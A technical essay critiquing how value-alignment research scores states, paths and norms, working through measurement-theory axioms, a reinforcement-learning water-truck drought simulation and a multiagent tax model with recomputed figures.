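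Two years earlier, *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) had put the neutral point at a Gini index of 0.25. It studies a two-player game, and the Gini index of two people can't exceed 0.5, so it uses the score 1 − 4·Gini, which runs from −1 to 1. If one player has 90% of the wealth, the Gini index is 0.4. That state scores −0.6 on the 2020 scale, which means it opposes equality, but it would score 0.2 on the 2022 scale, which means it promotes equality.

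To give zero a meaning, someone has to say which state is neutral. Luce and Suppes describe utility scales on which zero stands for no change from the status quo. A designer could likewise give an equity score of zero to the state that would result if the truck did nothing. A positive score would then mean that the truck had increased equity, although the same state could score differently on another day.

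Giving two scores the same bounds doesn't give them equal units either. In the 2022 tax model, ten agents try to evade their taxes, and the fairness score rises from −1 to 1 with the share of them who end up in the poorest group. Moving one evader into that group raises fairness by 0.2, and cutting the Gini index by 0.1 raises equality by the same amount. This exchange rate may be sensible, but using the same bounds for both scores doesn't justify it.

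Another convention is to give ranks equally spaced scores. For the value of personal gain, the 2020 paper ranks the four possible rewards in a round (0, 3, 6 and 9) and gives them scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. These rewards are equally spaced, but rewards of 0, 1, 6 and 100 would get the same four scores. A player who alternated between 0 and 100 would then have an average score of 0, lower than the 1/3 of a player who always got 6, despite earning about eight times as much.

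Gustav Fechner made a similar assumption in the nineteenth century. He measured the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. Luce and Suppes object that he gave no empirical grounds for treating those differences as equal.

### Comparing improvements directly

One way to justify the spacing is to ask people about it. Instead of asking which of two states is more equitable, a designer can ask which of two changes is the larger improvement. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out the conditions under which the answers produce a score in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Write s → s' for the change from s to s'. In plain terms, their axioms are:

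1. The comparison ranks every pair of changes and is transitive.
2. If s → s' is at least as large an improvement as t → t', then t' → t is at least as large an improvement as s' → s.
3. If s → s' is at least as large as t → t', and s' → s'' is at least as large as t' → t'', then s → s'' is at least as large as t → t''.
4. If s → s' is at least as large as t → t', and t → t' is not a change for the worse, then some state is better than s by exactly the amount of t → t', and some state is worse than s' by exactly that amount.
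5. Any series of equal, non-zero steps that stays between fixed limits is finite.

If all five hold, there is a score f such that s → s' is at least as large an improvement as t → t' exactly when f(s') − f(s) ≥ f(t') − f(t). Any two such scores differ only by an affine rescaling, so f is an interval scale.

The score comes from counting equal steps of improvement. Suppose people judge that raising the smallest village from 0 to 20 litres a head is as large an improvement as raising it from 20 to 50, or from 50 to 100. The states with 0, 20, 50 and 100 litres then score 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the steps in litres are unequal. Axiom 3 allows a designer to join steps end to end. Axiom 4 guarantees that a state one step higher exists whenever the remaining improvement is at least one step, and axiom 5 rules out improvements so large that no number of smaller ones could match them.

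This method can settle a question from the five-state example, in which the worst-off person had 100 litres in D, 150 in B and 200 in E. Different exact scores gave different answers about whether an hour in D and an hour in E have a higher average than two hours in B. The average is higher exactly when f(D) + f(E) is greater than 2f(B), meaning that B → E is a larger improvement than D → B. A designer can ask people directly which improvement is larger.

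With only a few states, axiom 4 usually fails because the model lacks the state that would mark the next equal step. Luce and Suppes note that the scores compatible with a finite set of such judgements have no simple description. If D scores 0, E scores 1 and people call D → B a larger improvement than B → E, then B can score anything between 0.5 and 1. That settles the comparison above in favour of B, but not whether four hours in B average more or less than one hour in D and three in E, which average 0.75.

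The method also assumes that people have stable opinions about the sizes of improvements. A designer can test this by checking people's answers against axiom 3. Asking how many times as equitable one state is as another would be quicker, but experiments on sensation suggest that the numbers people give may not be true ratios. Louis Narens derived two predictions from the assumption that people treat p as a true ratio when they adjust one stimulus to be p times as intense as another. First, doubling and then tripling should give the same result as tripling and then doubling. Second, both should match the result of a single request for six times the intensity. Luce and Suppes report that Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) confirmed the first prediction and clearly rejected the second.

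### Choosing between lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the spacing from choices under risk. A lottery here gives each of several states a stated probability. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

1. **Order.** The preference ranks every pair of lotteries and is transitive.
2. **Independence.** If lottery L is better than lottery M, then L mixed with any third lottery N is better than M mixed with N in the same proportions.
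3. **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.

The theorem states that these conditions hold exactly when some score u ranks lotteries by their expected score. Any two such scores again differ only by an affine rescaling.

If D scores 0 and E scores 1, B's score is the probability p at which people find B exactly as good as a lottery that gives E with probability p and D otherwise. By independence, this lottery can replace B inside any other lottery. If B's score is 0.7, for example, an even chance of B or D is as good as a 35% chance of E and a 65% chance of D, and its expected score is also 0.35. The same substitution reduces every lottery over these states to a single chance of E, with D otherwise.

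This kind of score suits the tax model of Montes and Sierra, where a set of rules is evaluated by the expected score of the final state. With 1 − 2·Gini, an even chance of ending with a Gini index of 0.2 or 0.6 is as good as a certain 0.4. With 1 − 2·Gini², the certain 0.4 is better, with a score of 0.68 compared with an expected 0.60. Both formulas rank states in the same order, but a person's preference between the even chance and the certain 0.4 can rule out at least one of them.

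Each axiom excludes some reasonable-looking views. Someone who would refuse any risk of a village running dry, whatever the possible gain, rejects continuity. Peter Diamond's well-known 1967 objection to independence applies to equity in particular. Suppose there is enough water for only one of two people, who are alike in every way, so giving it to either is equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is just as good as giving it to the first person, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. As with deontic egalitarianism, one reply is to include the history of the allocation in the state. Getting the water by coin toss is then a different state from being given it directly, so preferring the toss no longer violates independence.

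Many psychology experiments also cast doubt on the axioms as a description of how people choose. Even someone who satisfies them perfectly may score B differently in lotteries than in comparisons of improvements. A cautious person may judge D → B and B → E to be equal improvements, which puts B at 0.5, but still want a 70% chance of E before giving up B. The lottery score of 0.7 includes this caution. It is the right score for a program that maximises expected scores, but it overstates how much of the improvement from D to E has already happened at B.

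Neither method shows that averaging over hours is right, because neither uses judgments about sequences. The natural evidence for that is people's preferences between whole paths. Luce and Suppes describe a theory that can use such preferences, called additive conjoint measurement, which Debreu developed and Luce and Tukey developed independently. Its main condition, applied to hours, is that the ranking of two states in one hour never depends on what happens in the other hours. With only two hours, the theory also needs a further cancellation rule. Together with assumptions like axioms 4 and 5 above, these conditions give each hour a score, and the sum of the scores ranks the paths. If the same way of scoring states works for every hour, the program can average the scores. The main condition fails if, for example, people prefer a dry hour in one village to a dry hour in another only when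 the first village had water an hour earlier.

### Degrees of preference between two states

Sierra and colleagues start from differences, giving degrees of preference to pairs of states, and judge a norm by the average degree over all the transitions that occur under it. These degrees are differences in a single state score if and only if they add up along chains, meaning that the degree from s to s'' always equals the degree from s to s' plus the degree from s' to s''. Differences in a score always add up this way. Conversely, if the degrees add up, we can pick any state r as a reference and let f(s) be the degree from r to s. The degree from s to s' is then f(s') − f(s).

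Sierra and colleagues illustrate their model with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, α and β, either cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets 0. A state records each player's total so far. Four equations describe what α might mean by "equality". Write x and y for the totals of α and β before a round, and x' and y' for their totals after it. Totals never fall in this game, so three of the equations simplify to:

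Equation 7: min(x', y')/max(x', y') − min(x, y)/max(x, y)

Equation 9: (x' − x)/(2x') − (y' − y)/(2y')

Equation 10: (x' − x)/x'

The remaining equation, equation 8, multiplies equation 10 by min(x', y')/max(x', y'). The calculations below are not in the paper but come from putting numbers into its equations.

Equation 7 calculates a degree by subtracting one state's score from another's, where the score is the smaller total divided by the larger. The degrees for successive steps therefore add up to the degree for the whole sequence. When a program averages them over a ten-round game, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the difference between the final and starting scores, divided by ten. A game in which one player holds nearly everything until the last few rounds gets the same average as one that stays equal throughout, if both begin and end in the same states.

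Under Equation 10, the degrees of successive steps don't sum to the degree of the whole change. If α's total goes from 3 to 6 and then from 6 to 12, each step has a degree of 0.5, but going from 3 to 12 in one step has a degree of 0.75. The average degree therefore depends on how α gets from one total to the other. Over two rounds, α can get from 3 to 12 by gaining 3 and then 6, for an average of 0.5, or by gaining 9 and then nothing, for an average of 0.375.

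Equation 10 can still be derived from a state score. Its degrees a and b combine as a + b − ab, which Luce and Suppes show how to convert into ordinary addition by taking logarithms. The score is the logarithm of α's total, so going from 3 to 6 raises it as much as going from 6 to 12, and going from 3 to 12 raises it twice as much. The degrees rank improvements in the same order as this score does, but they are not proportional to the increases in the score.

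No such repair works for equation 9. It gives the move from (3, 3) to (6, 6) a degree of 0, so both states would need the same score. Moving from either state to (12, 6) would then have the same degree, but the degree is 0.125 from (3, 3) and 0.25 from (6, 6). Sierra and colleagues also describe the equation as a preference for personal gain only if equality is not lower, but it measures whether α's total grows by a larger proportion than β's. If α defects while β cooperates, the players can move from (3, 3) to (12, 3), which makes their totals unequal, and the degree is +0.375. If both move from (3, 3) to (12, 12), α gains just as much and the totals stay equal, but the degree is 0.

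The degrees in Equation 8 can't be derived from a state score either. The equation gives a degree of 0 to any change in β's total alone, so a state score would have to ignore that total. The moves from (3, 3) to (12, 12) and to (12, 3) would then have the same degree, but Equation 8 gives them 0.75 and 0.19.

Sierra and colleagues used the four equations to compare three norms: no tax, a tax of one third on all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. For each case they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. In most cases one player always made the same move and the other chose at random.

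Under equation 7, the incremental tax came first in all of those cases, and the other two norms tied. For instance, if α always defects, the players gain 60 and 15 on average over ten rounds without tax, and 35 and 15 with the incremental tax. Equations 8 and 9 also put the incremental tax first when β always defected, but otherwise gave three-way ties. Under equation 10, when α always cooperated, no tax came first, followed by the one-third tax and then the incremental tax. When both players chose at random, all three norms tied under every equation.

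The incremental tax fell from first to last when equation 10 replaced equation 7. The two equations rank states differently, one by equality and the other by α's wealth, so this is not the P and Q problem. As Sierra and colleagues intended, the experiment shows how much the results depend on what α means by the value, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

The ranking under equation 10 also seems to depend on the players' starting totals, which the paper does not give. If α always cooperates, the one-third tax leaves α with two thirds of every gain, and the incremental tax leaves half. Equation 10 depends only on the ratio between successive totals, so the three norms should tie if α started with nothing. If α started with some wealth, larger gains would raise the total by a larger proportion, which would produce the published order. Starting from zero would also make some degrees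 undefined, because equation 7 divides by the larger total.

The 2020 paper by Montes and Sierra uses the same game and happens to isolate the effect of the spacing between scores. For two players, its equality score of 1 − 4·Gini ranks states exactly as the score behind equation 7 does, but the two scores can rank sequences of states differently. Suppose one sequence runs from a state in which one player has nothing to a state of perfect equality, while in both states of another sequence the poorer player has 45% as much as the richer. The first sequence has the higher average under the score behind equation 7 (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average under the 2020 score (0.24 against 0).

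In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) adopt the pairwise degrees and average them in the same way, but concede in a footnote that preferences might not be additive. In their example, a self-driving car loses 0.2 when it goes from safe to unsafe and another 0.4 when it goes from unsafe to an accident. A rule of always driving slowly scores 0, because the car stays safe, and a rule that allows fast driving scores about −0.22. The slow rule would score higher with any negative numbers in place of −0.2 and −0.4, so this conclusion depends only on the order of the three states. Comparing a rule that often makes the car unsafe with one that rarely does but causes more accidents would depend on the sizes of the two losses, and Barez and Torr give no method for setting them.

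## Scoring a sequence of states, with a drought example

A truck that supplies four villages for days passes through many states, so a designer has to combine their scores into one score for the whole path. Three simple ways are to take the score of the last state, the average score or the lowest score. Each can favour a different path:

| Path | Scores hour by hour | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
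| 1 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | **0.65** |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Scoring just the last state makes sense when only the outcome matters, as when Montes and Sierra judge tax rules by the society they end in. In a drought, a village could go dry for a week without lowering the score, as long as its tank was full at the end. The average counts every hour, but it only makes sense if differences between scores are meaningful, and it lets good hours make up for bad ones. The minimum doesn't allow that, but after one very bad hour, nothing the truck does can raise the path's score, which leaves no basis for choosing a good recovery over a mediocre one.

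Adding up the scores ranks paths of equal length in the same order as averaging them, but the two methods can disagree when lengths differ. Ten hours at 0.5 add up to 5, and four hours at 0.9 add up to 3.6. If we subtract 1 from every score, the sums become −5 and −0.4, and the shorter path ranks higher. One remedy is discounting, which multiplies the score i steps ahead by γⁱ for some γ below 1. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 in a driving simulation because the simulation's episodes vary so much in length. With that γ and one step per hour, a dry hour three days away would count about half as much as a dry hour now.

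The 2024 drought paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses the plain average because its truck has no final state to reach and the length of the path should not affect the score.

### Limits on single steps

A path with a high average can include hours in which some people lack water for basic needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that such a path is unacceptable however high its average, so they also restrict which steps the truck may take. The idea comes from *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023), which used such restrictions to narrow down the possible courses of action, also in water distribution.

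The 2024 paper defines three rules. Each applies to every step of a path, from a state s to the next state t:

- **Greedy rule:** f(t) equals the highest score that any action available in s can reach.
- **ε rule:** f(t) is at most ε below that highest score.
- **τ rule:** f(t) is at least τ.

With ε = 0, the ε rule is the greedy rule, and with ε = 1 it excludes nothing if scores run from 0 to 1. The rule compares each step only with the alternatives available at that moment, so it sets no lower limit on the scores along a path. If the best next state scores 0.9, the truck may choose one that scores 0.8. If the best state it can reach from there also scores 0.8, it may then choose one that scores 0.7, and so on. The τ rule does set a lower limit, but the truck can't always follow it, because when the starting state is very unequal, every state within reach may score below τ.

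The greedy rule sometimes gives the best average too. According to the 2024 paper, it did so in the 2023 work for equity scores that satisfy the transfer principle. The score 1 − Gini also satisfies that principle, but in the larger simulation the greedy truck still does much worse than trucks that plan ahead.

### The simulation

The drought paper is usually dated 2024, but IIIA-CSIC (2023), a Spanish AI research institute, lists it among the papers accepted for the VALE 2023 workshop.

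In the simulation, roads connect a reservoir and four villages, and some of the roads are one-way. The truck holds 60,000 litres and takes about an hour to drive from one place to the next. It delivers water at villages in multiples of 15,000 litres and fills up completely at the reservoir. It can't return to the reservoir until it is empty, and if it enters a village with no road to another village, it has to unload everything there.

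How much water people use each hour depends on their village's reserve:

| Inhabitants | Litres per person per hour | When the reserve is high | Reserve that counts as high, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 100 | above 350 litres |
| 260 | 3.5 | 9 | above 250 litres |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 50 | 350 litres or more |
| 1,050 | 3.5 | 16 | above 100 litres |

The jump to 100 litres in the smallest village stands for irrigation. The score is 1 − Gini over all 2,335 inhabitants, as before.

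### Learning which deliveries pay off later

A greedy truck needs no training, because the program can predict the score of every possible next state and pick the highest. Finding the path with the best average score is harder, because there are soon too many paths to search. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation.

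Their first algorithm, ε-ADQL, keeps two such tables, Q₁ and Q₂. An entry estimates how much more score the truck will collect after an action than it would at its average rate. Every hour, the program does the following:

1. With probability p, it picks any available action at random. Otherwise it finds the actions that satisfy the ε rule and picks the one with the highest Q₁ + Q₂.
2. It carries out the action, call it a, and records the score r of the new state s'.
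3. It decides at random which table to update, and calls that one Q₁.
4. Among the actions that satisfy the ε rule in s', it finds the one with the highest entry in Q₂, call it a'.
5. It computes the error δ = r − r̂ + Q₂(s', a') − Q₁(s, a), where r̂ is its running estimate of the average score.
6. It raises r̂ by 0.01·δ and Q₁(s, a) by 0.03·δ.

Suppose the truck has averaged 0.80, the new state scores 0.90, the best entry for that state is 0.5 and the old entry was 0.4. Then δ is 0.2, so the old entry rises by 0.006. After many such corrections, the entry for an action reflects its later effects as well as its immediate ones.

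The published pseudocode differs from standard practice in two places. It replaces the old entry with 0.03·δ instead of adding 0.03·δ to it. It also uses Q₂ both to choose a' and to rate it, whereas double Q-learning normally chooses with one table and rates with the other, because using the same table for both tends to overestimate the value of the chosen action. These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the program, but anyone who reimplements the method should correct them.

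Training lasts 30,000 episodes, during which p falls from 0.3 to 0. Each episode starts with random water levels between 0 and 600 litres per person and ends after 1,440,000 litres, or 24 full loads. To keep the tables small, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort water levels into bands. Their printed thresholds make the bands 115 litres wide, so the tables don't distinguish a village with 5 litres per person from one with 110. The scores still use the exact levels.

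The second algorithm, ε-CADQL, adds the τ rule as a penalty, subtracting λ from the reward whenever the new state scores below τ. The penalty λ starts at 0 so that the truck can explore freely, and after each episode it rises by 0.0003 for every violation. It can't exceed R/V, where R is the average score before penalties and V is the share of steps that violate the rule.

This doesn't guarantee that paths without violations score higher than paths with them, whatever their average scores, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that it does. If R is 0.8 and V is 0.1, λ can be at most 8. A path of 100 steps that averages 0.95 with one violation then scores 0.95 − 8/100 = 0.87, more than a path that averages 0.80 with none. With a larger λ, the same problem occurs on longer paths, because a single violation lowers the score by λ divided by the number of steps.

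### What the trained trucks did

The main test starts in the first section's state A, with 0, 300, 200 and 200 litres per person, and runs until the truck has distributed 3,000,000 litres. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the greedy truck's score averaged 0.71, ε-ADQL's 0.842 and ε-CADQL's 0.812. The greedy truck's score fell below 0.7 many times, and ε-ADQL's fell below it once, at about the fortieth step. ε-CADQL's score stayed above 0.7 throughout, and its truck brought water to every village.

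Under the greedy rule, the truck never visited the village of 25 people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that a delivery to a large village usually does more for equity in the short term, and that even a small delivery gives the smallest village far more than its share. The minimum delivery of 15,000 litres would give each of its inhabitants 600 litres. The greedy rule does not account for how quickly that surplus disappears.

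The paper doesn't work this through, but its consumption rates make it easy to do. Here are the scores after one delivery of 15,000 litres to the smallest village, and after no delivery at all, if the truck then does nothing else:

| Hours later | Litres per person in the smallest village after the delivery | Score with the delivery | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.925 | 0.928 |
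| 2 | 400 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.899 | 0.893 |

The delivery lowers the score for an hour and raises it from then on, but a truck that looks only one step ahead considers only the first row. Once the village is down to 300 litres, its people use only 4 litres an hour, so that water lasts another 75 hours.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then ran the policies from 1,000 random starting states. They added a fourth truck, ADQL, which trained without the ε rule but had to obey it in the test. They also repeated the test with ε = 0.01 without retraining the trucks.

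| Policy | Average score, ε = 0.1 | Steps below 0.7 | Average score, ε = 0.01 | Steps below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADQL | 0.86 | 3.65% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| ε-ADQL | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | below 0.81 | at least 18% |
| ε-CADQL | about 0.82 | about 5.6% | 0.84 | 3.56% |

All three did better than the greedy truck in the medium and long run. Some of the violations were unavoidable, since a random start can be very unequal. For example, if the village of 1,000 has nothing and everyone else has equal amounts, the score is 0.57.

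Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the results at ε = 0.01 as evidence that ε-CADQL is robust, and it was the only one of the three that coped with the tighter rule. But its improvement is odd, because every action that the tighter rule allows was also available under the looser one. If training had found the best policy for ε = 0.1, that policy could not have done worse on both measures than the one for ε = 0.01. ADQL's lead in the first test also suggests that training did not always find the best policy. ADQL beat ε-ADQL at ε = 0.1, the restriction under which ε-ADQL had trained, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that ADQL had probably explored more states. The differences between the three may therefore partly reflect how far each had got in its training, and the paper gives no results from repeated training runs that would help to check this. The advantage of planning over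 acting greedily is larger and has a clear explanation.

### A score of 0.94 with a dry village

All these results measure success by the same score, so I checked how it rates the starting state, in which 25 people have no water. The calculation uses the paper's formula but does not appear in the paper. When everyone in a village has the same amount of water, the Gini index is a sum over all pairs of villages, divided by the total population times the total water. Each pair adds the product of its two populations and the difference in litres per person.

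For the starting state, with the villages of 1,000 and 1,050 combined because they have equal levels:

25·260·300 + 25·2,050·200 + 260·2,050·100 = 65,500,000

2,335 · 488,000 = 1,139,480,000

Gini = 65,500,000 / 1,139,480,000 = 0.0575, so the score is about 0.943.

Now give the smallest village 15,000 litres, before anyone uses any water. Its people have 600 litres each:

25·260·300 + 25·2,050·400 + 260·2,050·100 = 75,750,000

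2,335 · 503,000 = 1,174,505,000

Gini = 0.0645, so the score is about 0.936.

Ending the drought in the dry village therefore lowers the score, partly because the delivery is too large. A delivery of 5,000 litres, or 200 litres for each of these 25 people, would raise the score to 0.953, and any delivery of up to about 11,200 litres would raise it.

Smaller deliveries would not fix the underlying problem, which is that 25 people are about 1% of the population. Most of the measured inequality in the starting state comes from the 260 people who have 300 litres instead of 200. If a leak took 100 litres from each of them, the score would rise to 0.989, even though the smallest village would still be dry. The program would therefore rate the leak above the 5,000-litre delivery.

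That figure of 0.989 follows from a simple general rule. If 25 of the 2,335 people have nothing and the others all have x litres, then

Gini = (25 · 2,310 · x) / (2,335 · 2,310 · x) = 25 / 2,335 = 0.011,

whatever x is. More generally, when some people have nothing and the rest have equal shares, the Gini index is the proportion who have nothing. The limit τ = 0.7 therefore allows up to 700 people to go without. Both of the smaller villages could be dry for the entire run, and the score could still be 0.88.

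A stricter limit doesn't help either, because no value of τ guarantees anyone's minimum. To rule out a state in which the smallest village has no water, τ would have to be above 0.989, which would also rule out the starting state with an extra 200 litres for each person in that village. Because 1 − Gini doesn't depend on how much water there is, a state in which everyone has a single litre passes any limit.

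### A separate floor for each person

The designer can fix this by adding a requirement, separate from the equity score, that everyone has at least m litres in every state. Checking it in this simulation takes four comparisons per state, one for each village. The score 1 − Gini can then rank the paths that meet this requirement.

ε-CADQL needs only small changes to use it. The penalty can depend on the total shortfall, meaning the litres needed to bring everyone up to m, instead of on whether the equity score is below 0.7. With a floor of 50 litres, the starting state has a shortfall of 25 · 50 = 1,250 litres, and one visit to the smallest village removes it. Using the shortfall rather than a yes-or-no violation gives the truck credit for partial progress. The tables would also need a band that ends at the floor, or the truck could not tell a village just above it from one that is nearly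 dry.

The truck has to be able to maintain the floor. Keeping everyone above 100 litres would take 21,310 litres an hour, mainly because people in the largest village use 16 litres an hour when they have more than that. The truck would have to refill every 2.8 hours on average, and the shortest round trip takes two hours. If levels stay between 50 and 100 litres, the villages together use 8,185 litres an hour, so one full load lasts more than seven hours. A reserve of 50 litres would last people at least 12 hours at those rates. This reserve differs from the Spanish legal minimum, which is set in litres per day.

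A penalty still allows an occasional violation in exchange for a better average, as the example with λ = 8 showed. For a firm guarantee, the program has to check before each step and refuse any action that would leave the truck unable to reach every village in time. The ε rule can conflict with this guarantee. From the starting state, if there are roads to both villages, sending 15,000 litres to the largest one gives a score of 0.943 an hour later, and sending them to the smallest gives 0.925. The truck may choose either with ε = 0.1, but with ε = 0.01 it isn't allowed to help the dry village, so the floor has to take priority over the ε rule.

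### Orders of paths that rewards can't express

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum or an average of rewards. So far the designer has scored states and accepted the ranking of paths that follows from those scores. But people may also rank whole paths directly, and some of those rankings can't come from adding up rewards for states, whatever the rewards are.

Ranking paths by their worst state is one example of a ranking that no sum of state rewards can reproduce. Take two states, a (bad) and b (good), and paths that are two states long. The paths aa and ab tie, because the worst state in both is a, and bb is better than either. Suppose that summing some reward r over the states in each path gives these rankings. The tie requires r(a) + r(a) = r(a) + r(b), so r(a) = r(b). But then bb has the same sum as aa, when its sum should be higher. Attaching rewards to transitions instead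 of states works for paths this short, but leads to the same contradiction for paths that are three states long.

Taking turns causes a similar problem, which matters more for equity. Suppose that in state x the first of two villages gets the day's water, and in state y the second does. Someone who wants the villages to get equal amounts over two days will rank xy above both xx and yy. Ranking xy above xx requires r(y) > r(x), but ranking it above yy requires r(x) > r(y).

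When the number of states is finite, a general test shows whether any reward can reproduce an order over paths of equal length. A path's sum depends only on how often it visits each state. No reward can reproduce the order if there is a list of comparisons, with repeats allowed and at least one comparison strict, in which the better paths together visit every state exactly as often as the worse paths do. The better paths' sums would have to add up to more than the worse paths' and also to the same amount. If there is no such list, a suitable reward exists, by a standard theorem about linear inequalities. In the example of taking turns, the list is xy over xx and xy over yy, where both sides visit x twice and y twice.

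David Abel and colleagues studied this question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of paths. For each, they found tasks that no standard reward function can express. They also gave algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or show that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

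*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, gives exact conditions for preferences over lotteries of paths. The preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further condition about time. Without discounting, this condition requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B, an even chance of "t, then A" or "B" is exactly as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or "A". It can't matter which continuation the step comes before. Someone who cares about taking turns will reject this, since a delivery to the first village is worth more before a delivery to the second than before another to the first.

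A designer can often overcome these limits by including more history in the state. If each state records the lowest score so far, the reward at each step can be the change in that record. For scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.9, −0.3 and 0, which add up to the minimum of 0.6. For taking turns, the state can record how much each village has received. The program then has more states to learn about, which is a serious problem when it already has to sort water levels into bands 115 litres wide.

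Since the drought paper, the group has moved from writing scores by hand to learning them. In 2025 it published the study of train travellers, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues presented at the ECAI conference. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) outlines a proposal for values whose importance changes with context. Two papers from 2026 return to paths. One of them, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes outright that a path's alignment with a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps. That suits its running example of car journeys, where travel time and fuel use add up along the road.

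The other 2026 paper, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, starts from an order of paths, which could in principle include a preference for taking turns. It then covers only orders that summed rewards can represent, on the grounds that reward functions model most behaviour in such settings. Its experiments can't show how much this restriction leaves out, because their simulated people get their preferences from summed rewards.

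## Scoring rules and several values together, with a tax example

A designer often controls rules rather than single actions. A tax office, for instance, sets rates and fines, and what happens next depends on the people who pay or evade them. Montes and Sierra, as mentioned earlier, judge a set of rules, or norms, by the expected score of the state in which a simulated society ends. For norms N and a value v, this gives the alignment

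Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)],

where E is the average over all the ways the simulation can turn out. As with lotteries, this average makes sense only if the spacing of the scores reflects preferences under risk.

Sierra and colleagues had averaged over the changes along the way. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) switched to scoring the final state because they take the view of a policymaker with long-term targets, who cares how good that state is and not how society reached it. They also score the society as a whole instead of combining its members' preferences, which assumes that someone can observe everybody's wealth.

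### The tax model

The simulated society has 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to skip their taxes every time. Four norms govern each step:

1. **Tax:** the share of their wealth that members of each group pay into a common fund.
2. **Payback:** the share of the fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%. Members of a group split their share equally.
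3. **Detection:** the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50%.
4. **Fine:** what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

A set of norms therefore consists of twelve numbers, and a run lasts ten steps. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, so the model can't show how people would respond to a higher tax or a harsher fine.

The equality score is again 1 − 2·Gini, and the fairness score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. The combined score is the product of the two, made negative when both are negative.

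The search for good norms, described in the first section, keeps 100 candidates, runs each one 500 times and carries over the five best unchanged. It stops after 500 rounds, after 50 rounds without improvement, or once a candidate scores above 0.9. This takes up to 25 million runs. The searches for equality and fairness both passed 0.9, so they may have stopped before finding the best norms.

The table shows the results, including a fifth set of norms that maximises the lower of the two alignments.

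| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tax, no fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms chosen for equality tax every group at between 20% and 35% and bring the Gini index down to about 0.025. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, they also make most evaders the richest people in the society. The 2021 paper reports the same norms but says only that some evaders end up well above the average. The fairness score of −0.28 means that 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group on average, so the outcome seems to vary a lot between evaders. This has little effect on the equality score because evaders are only 5% of the population. The village of 25 people in the drought simulation was likewise too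 small a share of the population to show up in the equity score.

The norms chosen for fairness instead tax the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders end up, at 72% and 66%. They send 42% of the fund to the middle group, where most people pay their taxes. The poorest group pays 1% and gets back 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. Many law-abiding agents also lose most of their wealth, but this doesn't affect the fairness score, which is based only on evaders.

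Equality and fairness, as defined here, barely conflict. If 190 agents had 50 each and the ten evaders had 49, equality would be 0.998 and fairness 1. The trade-off in the table must therefore come from what these four norms can achieve in ten steps, or from the limits of the search.

### How much each norm contributes

To see which norms matter, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. They start from a baseline with no tax, equal payback to all groups, no detection and no fine. They then switch the four chosen norms on one at a time and record how much each one changes the alignment. The change depends on the order, so a norm's Shapley value is its average over all 24 orders:

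φᵢ = Σ [|M|! (3 − |M|)! / 4!] · [Algn(M with i) − Algn(M)],

where the sum covers every set M of the other three norms, including the empty set. The four values add up to the total improvement over the baseline. For equality, that is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Payback | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
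| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The values in the last column add up to 0.83, but the paper's appendix gives their sum as 0.88, and rounding explains at most 0.02 of the difference. The surprising zero for tax may therefore be an error. Even if it is correct, tax may still affect the combined score. A zero would mean no effect if switching on a norm never lowered that score, but it sometimes does, so gains in some orders may cancel losses in others.

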